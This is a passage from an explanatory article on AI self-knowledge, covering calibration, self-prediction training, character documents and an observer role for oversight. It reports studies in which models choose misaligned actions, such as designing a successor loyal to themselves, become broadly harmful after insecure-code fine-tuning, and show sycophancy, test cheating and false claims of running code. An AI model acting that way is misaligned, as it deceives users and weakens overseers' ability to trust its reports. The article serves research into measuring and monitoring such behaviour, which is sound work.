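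In a second game, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them the answer, and asked for a different one. A model that could work out what it had said would always change its answer. Even the best models changed theirs only about half as much as they should have, after allowing for changes that the new prompt would have caused anyway. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from OpenAI, had success on both question sets that strategies such as choosing at random could not explain. The pattern differed from that in the Delegate Game, so knowing whether one can answer may be a separate skill from knowing what one would say.

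Ackerman accepts that he may not have removed every surface cue, and that developers may have trained some models on facts about which questions they are good at. The results are still useful evidence about incentives, because the game rewards models for using their confidence and doesn't require them to rate it. Neither an instruction never to claim certainty nor a habit of claiming it would help a model choose the right questions to keep.

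### When knowing one's limits lowers a score

Suppose two copies of a model take a test of 100 questions with four options each. Both know 60 of the answers and have a 25 per cent chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One copy always guesses, and the other says "I don't know" when its confidence is below 50 per cent.

| Copy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
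|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The copy that abstains scores ten points lower on an ordinary benchmark, even though both copies have the same knowledge. Both should score 70 if the test required an answer to every question. A fair test of whether self-knowledge reduces ability therefore has to compare models when both must answer every question. Damani and colleagues' comparison comes close to this because their model gives an answer along with its confidence.

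Abstaining does deprive some users of useful answers, since ten of the withheld guesses would have been right. A programmer who can run each suggestion against tests may want every guess, while someone asking about a drug dose probably doesn't. Giving each answer with a confidence figure lets both users set their own threshold. Kalai and colleagues point out that such figures can sound unnatural, as in a reply that gives a birthday with 1/365 certainty, and that a reply can also express doubt by leaving out details or asking a question.

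Developers face another real conflict as long as leaderboards count only right answers, because a model that answers "I don't know" will rank below an equally able one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues think better training methods alone can't solve this, and that the field has to be persuaded to change its scoring.

Accurate confidence can raise the number of right answers when a system can act on it. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from their calibrated model and took a vote. Averaged over seven datasets, accuracy was higher when they weighted each vote by the model's stated confidence than when they counted all votes equally.

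## Can a model learn about itself from ordinary training data?

Graders can check a model's confidence against an answer key, but they have no answer key for its habits or character. The main counterargument to the incentive argument is that a model may not need a grader to learn about these, just as it learns capital cities from text without a separate reward for each one. Training data also contain a great deal about AI systems, and developers add documents about the character they want their model to have. Even examples that never mention the model carry information about it. For instance, a model fine-tuned on thousands of risky choices could in principle conclude that it takes risks.

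Ordinary training data can give a model self-knowledge only if the data are true of that particular model and the model connects them with itself.

### What models learn from text about AI

In 2024, Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, more than 13,000 questions that test whether a model knows what it is and what situation it is in. All 16 models they tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, fell far short of people on some tasks. Chat models did better than the base models they came from, although they were no better at general knowledge. Post-training may have given them information about being an assistant, or it may just have taught them to answer as one. A base model has no settled identity, so if someone asks whether it is a person or a program, it may answer as either.

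*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, because some characters are more likely than others to give the answer it contains. Documents about the Assistant are evidence too. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

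Pangolin didn't exist before this training, so the model cannot have discovered anything about it. The description came first and the behaviour followed. A self-description can therefore become accurate either because the model learns what it is already like or because training makes the model resemble what it has read.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found the second effect on a larger scale. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, making up about 1 per cent of the data. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The test presented scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's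 own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

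All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on descriptions of well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary web text. But the model trained on descriptions of badly behaved AI now also chose it less often than the ordinary model, so later training can cancel or even reverse the effect of such descriptions.

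Whether the documents changed how the models would act is less clear. Tice and colleagues say their test measures how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" persona will behave. The model chooses between two written options, which is closer to giving a self-report than to carrying out a long task. A model might choose the aligned option in the test but act differently during a task.

### Documents about the intended character

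Developers now write such descriptions deliberately. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which Marks and colleagues see as an attempt to create a new kind of character for the model to draw on. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing the specification of their intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. A post on Google's Gemini, *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, describes generating Reddit threads, emails and research papers from a world in which Gemini already has the desired traits. Such documents may be false when developers write them, because the training is meant to make them true.

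As of mid-2026, the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* described this kind of training as largely unexplored in the public literature. The most detailed public account is *Open Character Training* (2025), in which Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues gave three small open models 11 personas, such as sarcastic, loving or nonchalant. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model role-played the persona from its constitution to produce the preferred answers for DPO, and the small model's ordinary answers served as the rejected ones.

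The newly trained model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it to imitate these texts. They call this stage introspection, but they don't compare the texts with any record of the model's behaviour. For example, a Llama 3.1 8B trained to be nonchalant made up an explanation of its name, "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", and listed eight guiding principles that restated the constitution.

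Maiya and colleagues tested whether the models had taken on the personas by observing their choices rather than asking them, because earlier studies had found that self-reports correlate only weakly with how people perceive an assistant. They told the model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which, and had another model judge which one it had chosen. They used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits. The training made models choose the intended traits more often and opposing traits less often. It also made the three models more alike, raising the average correlation between their rankings from 0.44 to 0.87.

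This suggests that the models came to resemble their constitutions. A self-description taken from the constitution would be more accurate than before, but it would fit the other two models nearly as well. It would also miss anything the training had failed to change. A commercial assistant that quotes its developer's specification has the same problem, because the specification describes what the developer intended. It is uncertain how closely production models match these documents. A project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, proposes to measure this by splitting Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's equivalent into 197, then testing models in adversarial conversations.

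### Learning from someone else's description

Most text about AI describes other systems. It was also written before the model existed, so it may describe an earlier version with different abilities. At best, a model can learn from this text what assistants are generally like. That would explain why Blandfort and Pawar found that models' self-reports fitted other models almost as well as the models that gave them.

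Training text can even give a model the wrong name. After DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, TechCrunch reported that the model often identified itself as ChatGPT, a rival company's chatbot. The web contains many ChatGPT conversations, and a model that learns to predict them also learns to predict the assistant's name. RLHF Book mentions that developers remove phrases such as "as an AI model built by..." from training data. They can also add examples with the right name, so a model's identity is one of the easiest facts for a developer to correct.

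Some mistaken self-descriptions come from text about people. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues also describe a Claude model running a vending-machine business that promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. The researchers attribute these claims to the network modelling the Assistant on human characters. In another case, they started Claude Opus 4's reply with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. They think it extremely implausible that its training had encouraged such a goal.

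A self-description can thus be detailed and fluent but contain no information about the system that produced it. Marks and colleagues accept that the Assistant character is a different kind of thing from the network. Knowledge of the character may help a model predict its own tone or values, but it would not reveal how the network adds two numbers.

### Describing behaviour learned from examples

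A model's own fine-tuning data are much more specific to it than web text. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Tell Me About Yourself* that models could describe behaviour they had learned from examples, although none of the examples described it. In one case given by Lindsey, they asked a model fine-tuned on risky choices about its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that a model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

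Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with open models. One experiment used a word game in which the model tries to get a person to say a target word without saying it itself. To change each network as little as possible, they added a very small set of trainable weights at one layer.

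| Trained behaviour | Model | Example of a question | Answers that matched the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky options | Gemma 2 9B | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Is the code you write secure? | 85% |
| Getting a person to say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 66% |
| Getting a person to say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | The same, with "spring" as the target | 56% |

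Their tables give no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so we can't easily tell how much the training added. The fine-tuning is unlikely to have just made a model more willing to say anything bad about itself. When Bozoukov and colleagues extracted the change that made a model call itself risk-seeking and applied it to questions about code security, only about 20 per cent of the answers described the code as insecure. The self-reports were specific to the behaviour, although the researchers suggest that the models may be adopting a separate persona for each task.

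*Introspection Adapters*, published in 2026, calls this untrained ability unreliable. Part of the reason may lie in how it works.

### One concept behind the choice and the report

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied versions of Gemma 3 12B trained to make consistently risky or consistently safe choices. In each version, the trained weights pushed the model's activations in nearly the same direction on every input. For the safe version, the words this direction made more likely included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. Adding the direction to the original model, without the fine-tuning, was enough to make it describe itself correctly.

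Wang and colleagues suggest that the network already has a general concept of risk, which affects both its choices and its words. Fine-tuning strengthens this concept because doing so improves the choices, and the self-description changes as a side effect. The earlier Spider-Man comparison proposed this kind of shared source for behavior and self-description.

The same thing happens with facts unrelated to the model. After training on distances between "City 12345" and other places, Gemma could sometimes name the real city. After training on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, it could describe the function. So the model has a general ability to put learned patterns into words, and in the risk experiment the pattern was in its own choices.

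Lindsey goes further, writing that the risk result requires models to use privileged access to their own internals. He also sees the success of a single added direction as a sign of an introspective mechanism. But an outsider who read the fine-tuning examples could see that they favour risk, so a correct answer of "risk-seeking" doesn't show privileged access. A useful control would be to ask the fine-tuned model about other assistants. If it called them risk-seeking too, the training would have made the concept more prominent everywhere.

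A single concept is also a poor way to report behaviour that depends on circumstances. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and to avoid them otherwise. The trained model behaved correctly on almost all new examples, but it was worse than the original model at reporting that it had a trigger. Betley and colleagues had got better results on this task, so the failure may depend on the model or the training method.

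### Do self-reports follow behaviour when it changes?

To test whether a model's behaviour and self-reports share a source, researchers can train the behaviour in one direction and then back, and see whether the self-reports follow. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) did roughly this with three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned some copies on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Both kinds of data can make a model broadly harmful, which is called emergent misalignment. They then fine-tuned the same copies on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured harmful replies, asked the model which of two actions it would prefer in hypothetical situations, and had it rate itself on scales such as harmless to harmful.

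| Data | Stage | Measured harmfulness | Stated preference for harmful actions | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | After wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Trivia | After correct answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Code | After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Code | After secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

All scores run from 0 to 1 and are averages over the three model sizes. Before any of this training, measured harmfulness was about 0.07.

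The self-ratings moved in the right direction both times, and across all 15 versions of the models they correlated at 0.79 with measured harmfulness. But the corrective trivia training undid less than half of the rise in measured harmfulness, while the self-ratings fell most of the way back. The full-sized GPT-4.1 returned close to its original behaviour, but the smaller models stayed much more harmful than their self-ratings indicated, so those ratings would have wrongly reassured a user who relied on them.

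The measurements may exaggerate this gap. Vaugrante and colleagues scored only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt, so a model that had mostly improved could still score badly. They also acknowledge that a model may learn to call itself misaligned without examining itself. Their results show that self-reports can change with new training, though self-reports and behaviour can change by different amounts.

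Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found a more complete separation. They added directions to the activations of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then gave them personality questionnaires and two games in which pursuing a larger reward risks losing it. The directions came from different sources:

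- Directions based on descriptions of a risk-taking person, or of a personality associated with risk-taking, changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. They changed play in none of the 40 corresponding combinations with the games.
- Directions based on the model's own choices in a game changed play in all 16 combinations, but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires.
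- Directions based on instructions to take or avoid risks in a game changed both, though only about a third of their effect on play remained after the researchers removed cues such as "choose a larger number".

By combining directions, the researchers could even make a model describe itself as cautious while it played more riskily.

This seems to conflict with the finding that one direction changed both Gemma's choices and its self-description. The training data may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma on a variety of scenarios, so a general concept of risk was the simplest thing for it to learn. The directions that Kocielnik and colleagues took from one game kept only 7 per cent of their effect in the other, which suggests that they represented a way of playing that particular game. If so, a model would be able to describe behaviour it had learned in many settings, but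 not a habit confined to one. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on a single game, another on several games and a third on varied scenarios, then comparing their self-reports.

The result is also a reason for caution about character documents, because a description can change what a model says about itself without changing how it behaves. But briefly adding a direction is very different from training on millions of documents, so the result doesn't show that such training would also fail to change behaviour.

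### Predicting one's own next word

Ordinary fine-tuning can also improve a model's predictions of what it is about to say. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions, with replies whose first or second word was drawn at random from a set of 50 labels. For example, the model might learn to begin with "copper" when asked why cats purr. They then gave it the question and asked, "What will my first word likely be?" Its predictions improved, even though it had never seen this request in training. They restricted its output to the 50 labels, so a random guess would be right 2 per cent of the time.

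Because the labels were random, the model couldn't have worked them out from general knowledge, but it didn't need to understand the request either. It had learned to produce "copper" after a question about cats, and since it could output only labels, it might produce "copper" whatever else the prompt asked. Naphade and colleagues themselves say that the model learns to associate its answers to prompts with introspective questions about those prompts, and they think this explains how introspection arises without explicit training.

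The results for second words could be more informative. If the same copy learned two labels for each question, it had to skip the first one to answer correctly, which a simple habit would not explain. The paper doesn't make clear whether one copy learned both.

As a better control, researchers could ask the fine-tuned model what *another* model's first word would be. If it still answered "copper", it would be repeating an association. Researchers could also alter its activations so that its actual first word changed. If its prediction changed too, that would be evidence that the prediction depends on the state that produces the word.

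The paper's wider benchmark includes tasks in which a model predicts a word in its own reply or its eventual choice in an ethical dilemma. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues forbade written reasoning to stop the models from rehearsing their answers. But to predict the first word of its reply, a model only has to begin answering, which takes a single run of the network. This gives it a real advantage over other models, but wouldn't help it describe how it behaves across a thousand conversations.

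### Which facts ordinary data can supply

The assistant in the earlier example gives in 30 per cent of the time when users object. It could learn from web text that assistants tend to give in, and from its developer's documents that it is supposed to stand firm. If its fine-tuning examples were full of agreeable replies, it might learn to call itself agreeable. But it would not learn from any of these sources that it gives in 30 per cent of the time, or that it does so more often on law than on arithmetic.

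A model can sometimes learn quantities about itself from training examples. Lindsey describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. But the researchers had built those weights into the training examples. How often an assistant gives in usually depends on several stages of training, and that rate may not be present in any set of examples.

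Other facts are harder to learn from ordinary training data. Text written before a conversation can't record which hint changed the model's answer in that conversation, or what was happening in its network then. A model can learn from text which subjects are hard for AI, but it needs some internal signal to know whether it can answer a particular question.

A developer who wants an assistant to know how often it gives in has to measure the rate first and then include the result in its training, but that training might change the rate.

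## Can accurate self-description be trained directly?

Developers can give a model the missing incentive to describe itself accurately by measuring what it does, turning the measurements into questions and answers about it, and training it on those. Graders can then check a self-description against the measurements instead of judging it by how it sounds. This works for some kinds of question. But the model might learn only the answers it was trained on, and the training might change the behaviour that developers measured.

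### Predicting one's own replies

Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same record of Llama's replies, and Llama became better than GPT-4o at predicting properties of those replies. Each of the 30,000 training examples contained a prompt and a question about a property of Llama's reply, such as its second character or whether it would favour the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers asked about properties because a model asked to predict the whole reply could have ignored the question and answered the prompt. They forbade written reasoning and tested the models on the same properties with new kinds of prompts. For example, a model that had learned to predict the second character of a Wikipedia completion had to do the same for a list of animals.

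Before this training, the models were about as accurate as someone who always guessed the most common answer. With training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

| Model whose replies were predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

The advantage held in both directions, so it can't be due to one model being more capable. More data didn't remove it either, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. Although the training examples gave only Llama's most likely reply, its predictions on the animal lists came to reflect how often it would give each possible reply. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while the gap for the model trained as an outsider was 21.3 points.

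Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself by beginning to compute its reply to the quoted prompt, then working out the property the question asks about. This would explain why the method failed for long replies, which a model can't compute in a single run of the network. Even after training, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story.

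Llama had no advantage in predicting its own sycophancy either. It learned to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer, with 74.5 per cent accuracy where guessing would give 50. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, reached 76.5 per cent. Llama had therefore learned something true about itself, but another model could learn as much from the same data.

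Later tests have also had mixed results. Models trained to predict themselves don't always do better than other models, according to a 2026 paper by Zeng, Assis and Wang, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, as cited in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage when they trained two small models to predict the effects of prompt edits.

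Even when a model has learned its record accurately, the training may have made that record out of date.

### The moving target

Suppose an assistant gives in to users' objections 30 per cent of the time. Its developers train it to report that rate, and it learns to do so perfectly. But the training also makes it firmer, so it now gives in only 20 per cent of the time. Its report of 30 per cent would get full marks on a test that used the old record, but it is now 10 percentage points too high.

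The developers could measure the new rate and train the original model again on the corrected record. But the new record may produce slightly different behaviour. Suppose that training on a record with rate *b* always gives a model whose actual rate is 14 + 0.2*b*, in per cent:

| Round | Rate in the record and in the model's report | Actual rate after training | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
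| 1 | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 2 |
| 3 | 18% | 17.6% | 0.4 |

The errors shrink towards zero, and the rate settles at 17.5 per cent, where the record and the behaviour match. This happens because a change of 10 points in the record changes the behaviour by only 2. If it changed the behaviour by more than 10, each round would make the error larger.

Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, and they ran one round of such training on four models. The models learned to predict their own acquiescence gap, a measure of their tendency to agree, for different categories of question. The table gives correlations on 40 categories left out of training.

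| Model | Before training: predictions and own behaviour | After training: predictions and new behaviour | After training: predictions and old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves. The moving-target problem is clearest in Qwen, whose predictions fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, also partly describes the model it used to be, but in the figures they print, Llama's predictions fitted its new behaviour better. If those figures are right, Llama's self-description changed along with its behaviour, even though the record stayed the same.

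### How far the training carries over

The same training also made the models' self-reports more accurate on the comparisons between demographic groups. Part of this gain did not come from self-knowledge, because fine-tuning can make a model behave more like other models, and any generic description then fits it better. Blandfort and Pawar therefore subtracted the improvement in a forecast that averages the other models' behaviour. This reduced the gain in correlation from 0.41 to 0.29 for Gemma and from 0.22 to 0.09 for Llama. DeepSeek's adjusted gain was 0.14, but its self-reports had improved by only 0.04. The rest came from the forecast becoming less accurate as DeepSeek's behaviour became less typical.

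Little of this carried over to other behaviours. Averaged over all the evaluations, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour rose by no more than 0.04 in any of the four models.

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' kind of training, with 30,000 examples about properties of single replies. They then tested the same trained models on both single replies and general tendencies:

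| Model | Accuracy about its next reply, before and after | Correlation of self-reports with behaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

A model can evidently become much better at predicting what it will say next while learning almost nothing about how often it behaves in a given way. Blandfort and Pawar would expect this if no single run of the network represents that rate. Training could then teach the model to report a reply it is about to give, but for a rate it could only teach the model to associate a type of question with a memorised number.

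### Explanations that follow behaviour

Binder and colleagues had already seen a model's description of itself change without further training in self-description. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using data that contained no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new replies 35.4 per cent of the time and its old ones 21.7 per cent.

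*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect more systematically. In the main task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "Hint: A". The model then had to say whether its answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. The researchers found the correct explanations by running the original model with and without each hint, and kept these labels fixed during training.

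They trained the model to minimise:

*L* = E[−log *p*(*e* | *q*)] + λ E[KL(*p*₀(*y* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*y* | *x*))]

In the first term, *q* is a question about the model and *e* is the recorded explanation, so the term falls as the model gives that explanation a higher probability. The second term covers ordinary prompts *x* and answers *y*. KL measures how far the model's answer probabilities *p* have moved from the original ones, *p*₀, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that change. If λ is 0, training can change the model's ordinary answers without penalty.

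Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it. Its training label is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the model changes during training and starts answering B in both cases, the label is out of date, and a model that had only memorised its labels would still repeat the outdated one.

With the penalty in place, the explanations usually followed the model's new behaviour, an effect Guo and colleagues call introspective coupling. They matched the new behaviour in about 88 per cent of cases and the original model's behaviour in 78.5 per cent, even though only the original model's behaviour had been used as training labels. When the two behaviours differed, the explanation matched the new one 79 per cent of the time. That figure was 82 per cent in a second test, on moral judgements of people in Reddit posts, and 63 per cent in a third, on whether the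 model would refuse a request from a user in a given role. Before the training, Qwen had explained itself correctly in only 14 to 18 per cent of cases, even with worked examples in the prompt.

To check whether the drifted behaviour was simply easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the drifted model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the drifted model correctly 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the drifted model itself. This is a fairer comparison than GPT-4o was for Llama, because the copy and the drifted model began with the same weights.

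The team also copied activations from one prompt into another, at many layers and positions, and measured how much each change affected the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model. The explanation therefore seems to depend on some of the computation that produces the answer. The explanation also has to state the answer the model would give without the hint, and for that answer the link was weaker and held in only one direction.

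### When the coupling appears

A small penalty was enough to produce coupling, which appeared once λ reached about 0.005. Without a penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one, which is the moving-target problem again.

Guo and colleagues propose that coupling depends on the labels agreeing with the model's current behaviour throughout training. To test this, they replaced the fixed labels with new ones at every step and varied the share that were correct for the current model. Coupling appeared when at least 70 per cent were correct. At 60 per cent or below, the explanations became poor for both the original and the current model. The model's distance from its original behaviour was about the same throughout, so how well the labels match its current behaviour seems to matter more than how far it has moved from the original.

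The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete. A higher learning rate moved the model further from its labels but strengthened the coupling. Training a small set of added weights (a low-rank adapter) instead of the whole network caused less drift, but the coupling disappeared unless the adapter was fairly large. The 70 per cent threshold is also unlikely to apply generally. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen on labels from Llama 3.1 8B, which matched Qwen's own only 53 per cent of the time. Qwen's explanations still fitted Qwen better than Llama, though their accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent.

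The most useful result for developers may be that explanations stayed coupled to the model's behaviour during other training. The researchers mixed the explanation examples with ordinary post-training data, such as real user conversations or warm, empathetic replies that tend to make a model more sycophantic. The added data changed the model's behaviour but contained no explanations. In all four combinations of tasks and data, the explanations fitted the model's new behaviour better than its old behaviour, and were more accurate than those of a model trained only on the explanation examples.

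*Self-CTRL* (2026), by Pres and colleagues, instead uses reinforcement learning to reward consistency between a model's explanations and its behaviour. If explanations are compared with the model's current behaviour, the training target can't go out of date. However, a model could also earn this reward by changing its behaviour to fit its explanation. That would be welcome if the explanation were "I judged this on the evidence", but it would not show that the model had known itself beforehand.

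### Single answers and general tendencies

Guo and colleagues' results look much better than Blandfort and Pawar's, perhaps because models can describe a single answer more easily than a tendency. A question about a hint's effect contains the whole exam question, so the network processes the text it would need to answer the exam question and can reuse that computation to describe the effect. A question such as "How often do you give in on law?" contains no particular case to process. Blandfort and Pawar's second experiment supports this explanation, because the same trained models improved on single replies but not on tendencies.

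Some evidence, however, suggests that models can be trained to describe themselves more accurately. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different factors, then trained them to report those weights more accurately. The improvement carried over to decisions for which the researchers had not set the weights. A weight that affects many decisions is more like a tendency than like a single reply. But it may be easier to report than a sycophancy rate, because the same weight applies to every relevant decision, while a model may give in to users for different reasons in different conversations.

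The two teams also used different models, tasks and training methods. A direct comparison would train some copies of one model on questions about single answers and others on questions about rates, with and without a penalty for changing behaviour in each group. If only the copies trained on single answers gave explanations that tracked later changes in their behaviour, the kind of question would account for the difference in results.

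Blandfort and Pawar suggest a test that needs no training. The tester shows a model all the questions on which its rate is based and asks for the rate, then asks about each question separately and averages the answers. If the second method works better, the model has trouble combining many cases. A developer could then get a rate from a model that can predict only its individual replies, but it would be simpler to run the model on those questions and count, as Binder and colleagues point out about their own tasks.

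### A separate observer

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* offers the most practical version of this training so far, adding an observer role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant, can see the conversation up to any point, and speaks about the assistant in the third person. The assistant never sees the observer's questions or answers. Developers can therefore train the observer for accuracy alone, while they must also train the assistant to be pleasant and useful.

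The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 50,000 questions. For half of them, the researchers sampled five of the assistant's replies to a prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote questions whose answers fitted at least four of the replies. The observer had to answer from the prompt alone. The other half were about replies the assistant had already given under an instruction, such as to speak like a pirate. The observer had to describe the resulting behaviour without seeing the instruction. A second stage used reinforcement learning on questions with verified answers. During nearly all of the training, the researchers also trained the assistant to stay close to its original behaviour.

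They tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour that were not in its training: sycophancy, false answers to people who mention a harmful purpose, cheating on coding tests, false claims such as being human or having run code, and estimates that shift when a good or bad cause depends on them. To decide whether an answer was sycophantic, for example, they asked the assistant the same question repeatedly, with and without the user's opinion. The observer then had to say whether the assistant would have reached a different conclusion without that opinion.

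The score is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the behaviour gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. If a method rates two sycophantic answers 0.8 and 0.4, and two independent answers 0.6 and 0.1, the sycophantic answer gets the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs of one sycophantic and one independent answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

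| Who judges the assistant | Training for this purpose | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Observer role in the same model | Checked facts about the assistant | 0.907 |
| The assistant itself | Similar facts, in the first person | 0.877 |
| The assistant itself | General examples of honest answers | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, reading the transcript | None | 0.828 |
| A decoder reading the assistant's activations | Questions about activations | 0.796 |
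| The assistant itself | None | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, a larger model | The observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, a larger model | The observer's data | 0.647 |

(The paper's text gives 0.684 for Inkling-Small, but the highest average in its detailed results is 0.663.)

Training the assistant itself brought most of the improvement, from 0.776 to 0.877. The separate role added 0.03, although the two versions also differed somewhat in their reinforcement learning.

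The observer's high score seems to come more from imitation than from reward. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the observer scored about 0.90 when it answered immediately. Reinforcement learning then trained it to reason before answering and raised its score in that mode from 0.719 to 0.823. The researchers think reasoning scored lower mainly because the observer then had to state a percentage, while its immediate answers could be scored from token probabilities, which are finer-grained.

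### Ignorance or misreporting

Honesty training raised the assistant's score from 0.776 to 0.864, although its examples of honest answers came from another model and contained no record of Qwen's behaviour. This suggests that the untrained assistant could have given better answers than it did. Adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised the score to 0.884. The observer's remaining lead came almost entirely from the shifting-estimates test, where it scored 0.890 and the honesty-trained assistant scored 0.767. The two were level on average across the other four tests.

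For many of these questions, the assistant may have had the information but withheld it. A model is more likely to be unaware that its estimates shift with a cause, because the cause could bias it without the model having any record of the bias. This comparison is not conclusive, since general honesty training may also make a model read its own transcript more critically, as it would someone else's.

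### Does the observer have privileged access?

The researchers see the low scores of Inkling-Small and Nemotron as evidence that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's weights. They relate this to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), in which Belinda Li and colleagues found a similar advantage for models explaining their own computations.

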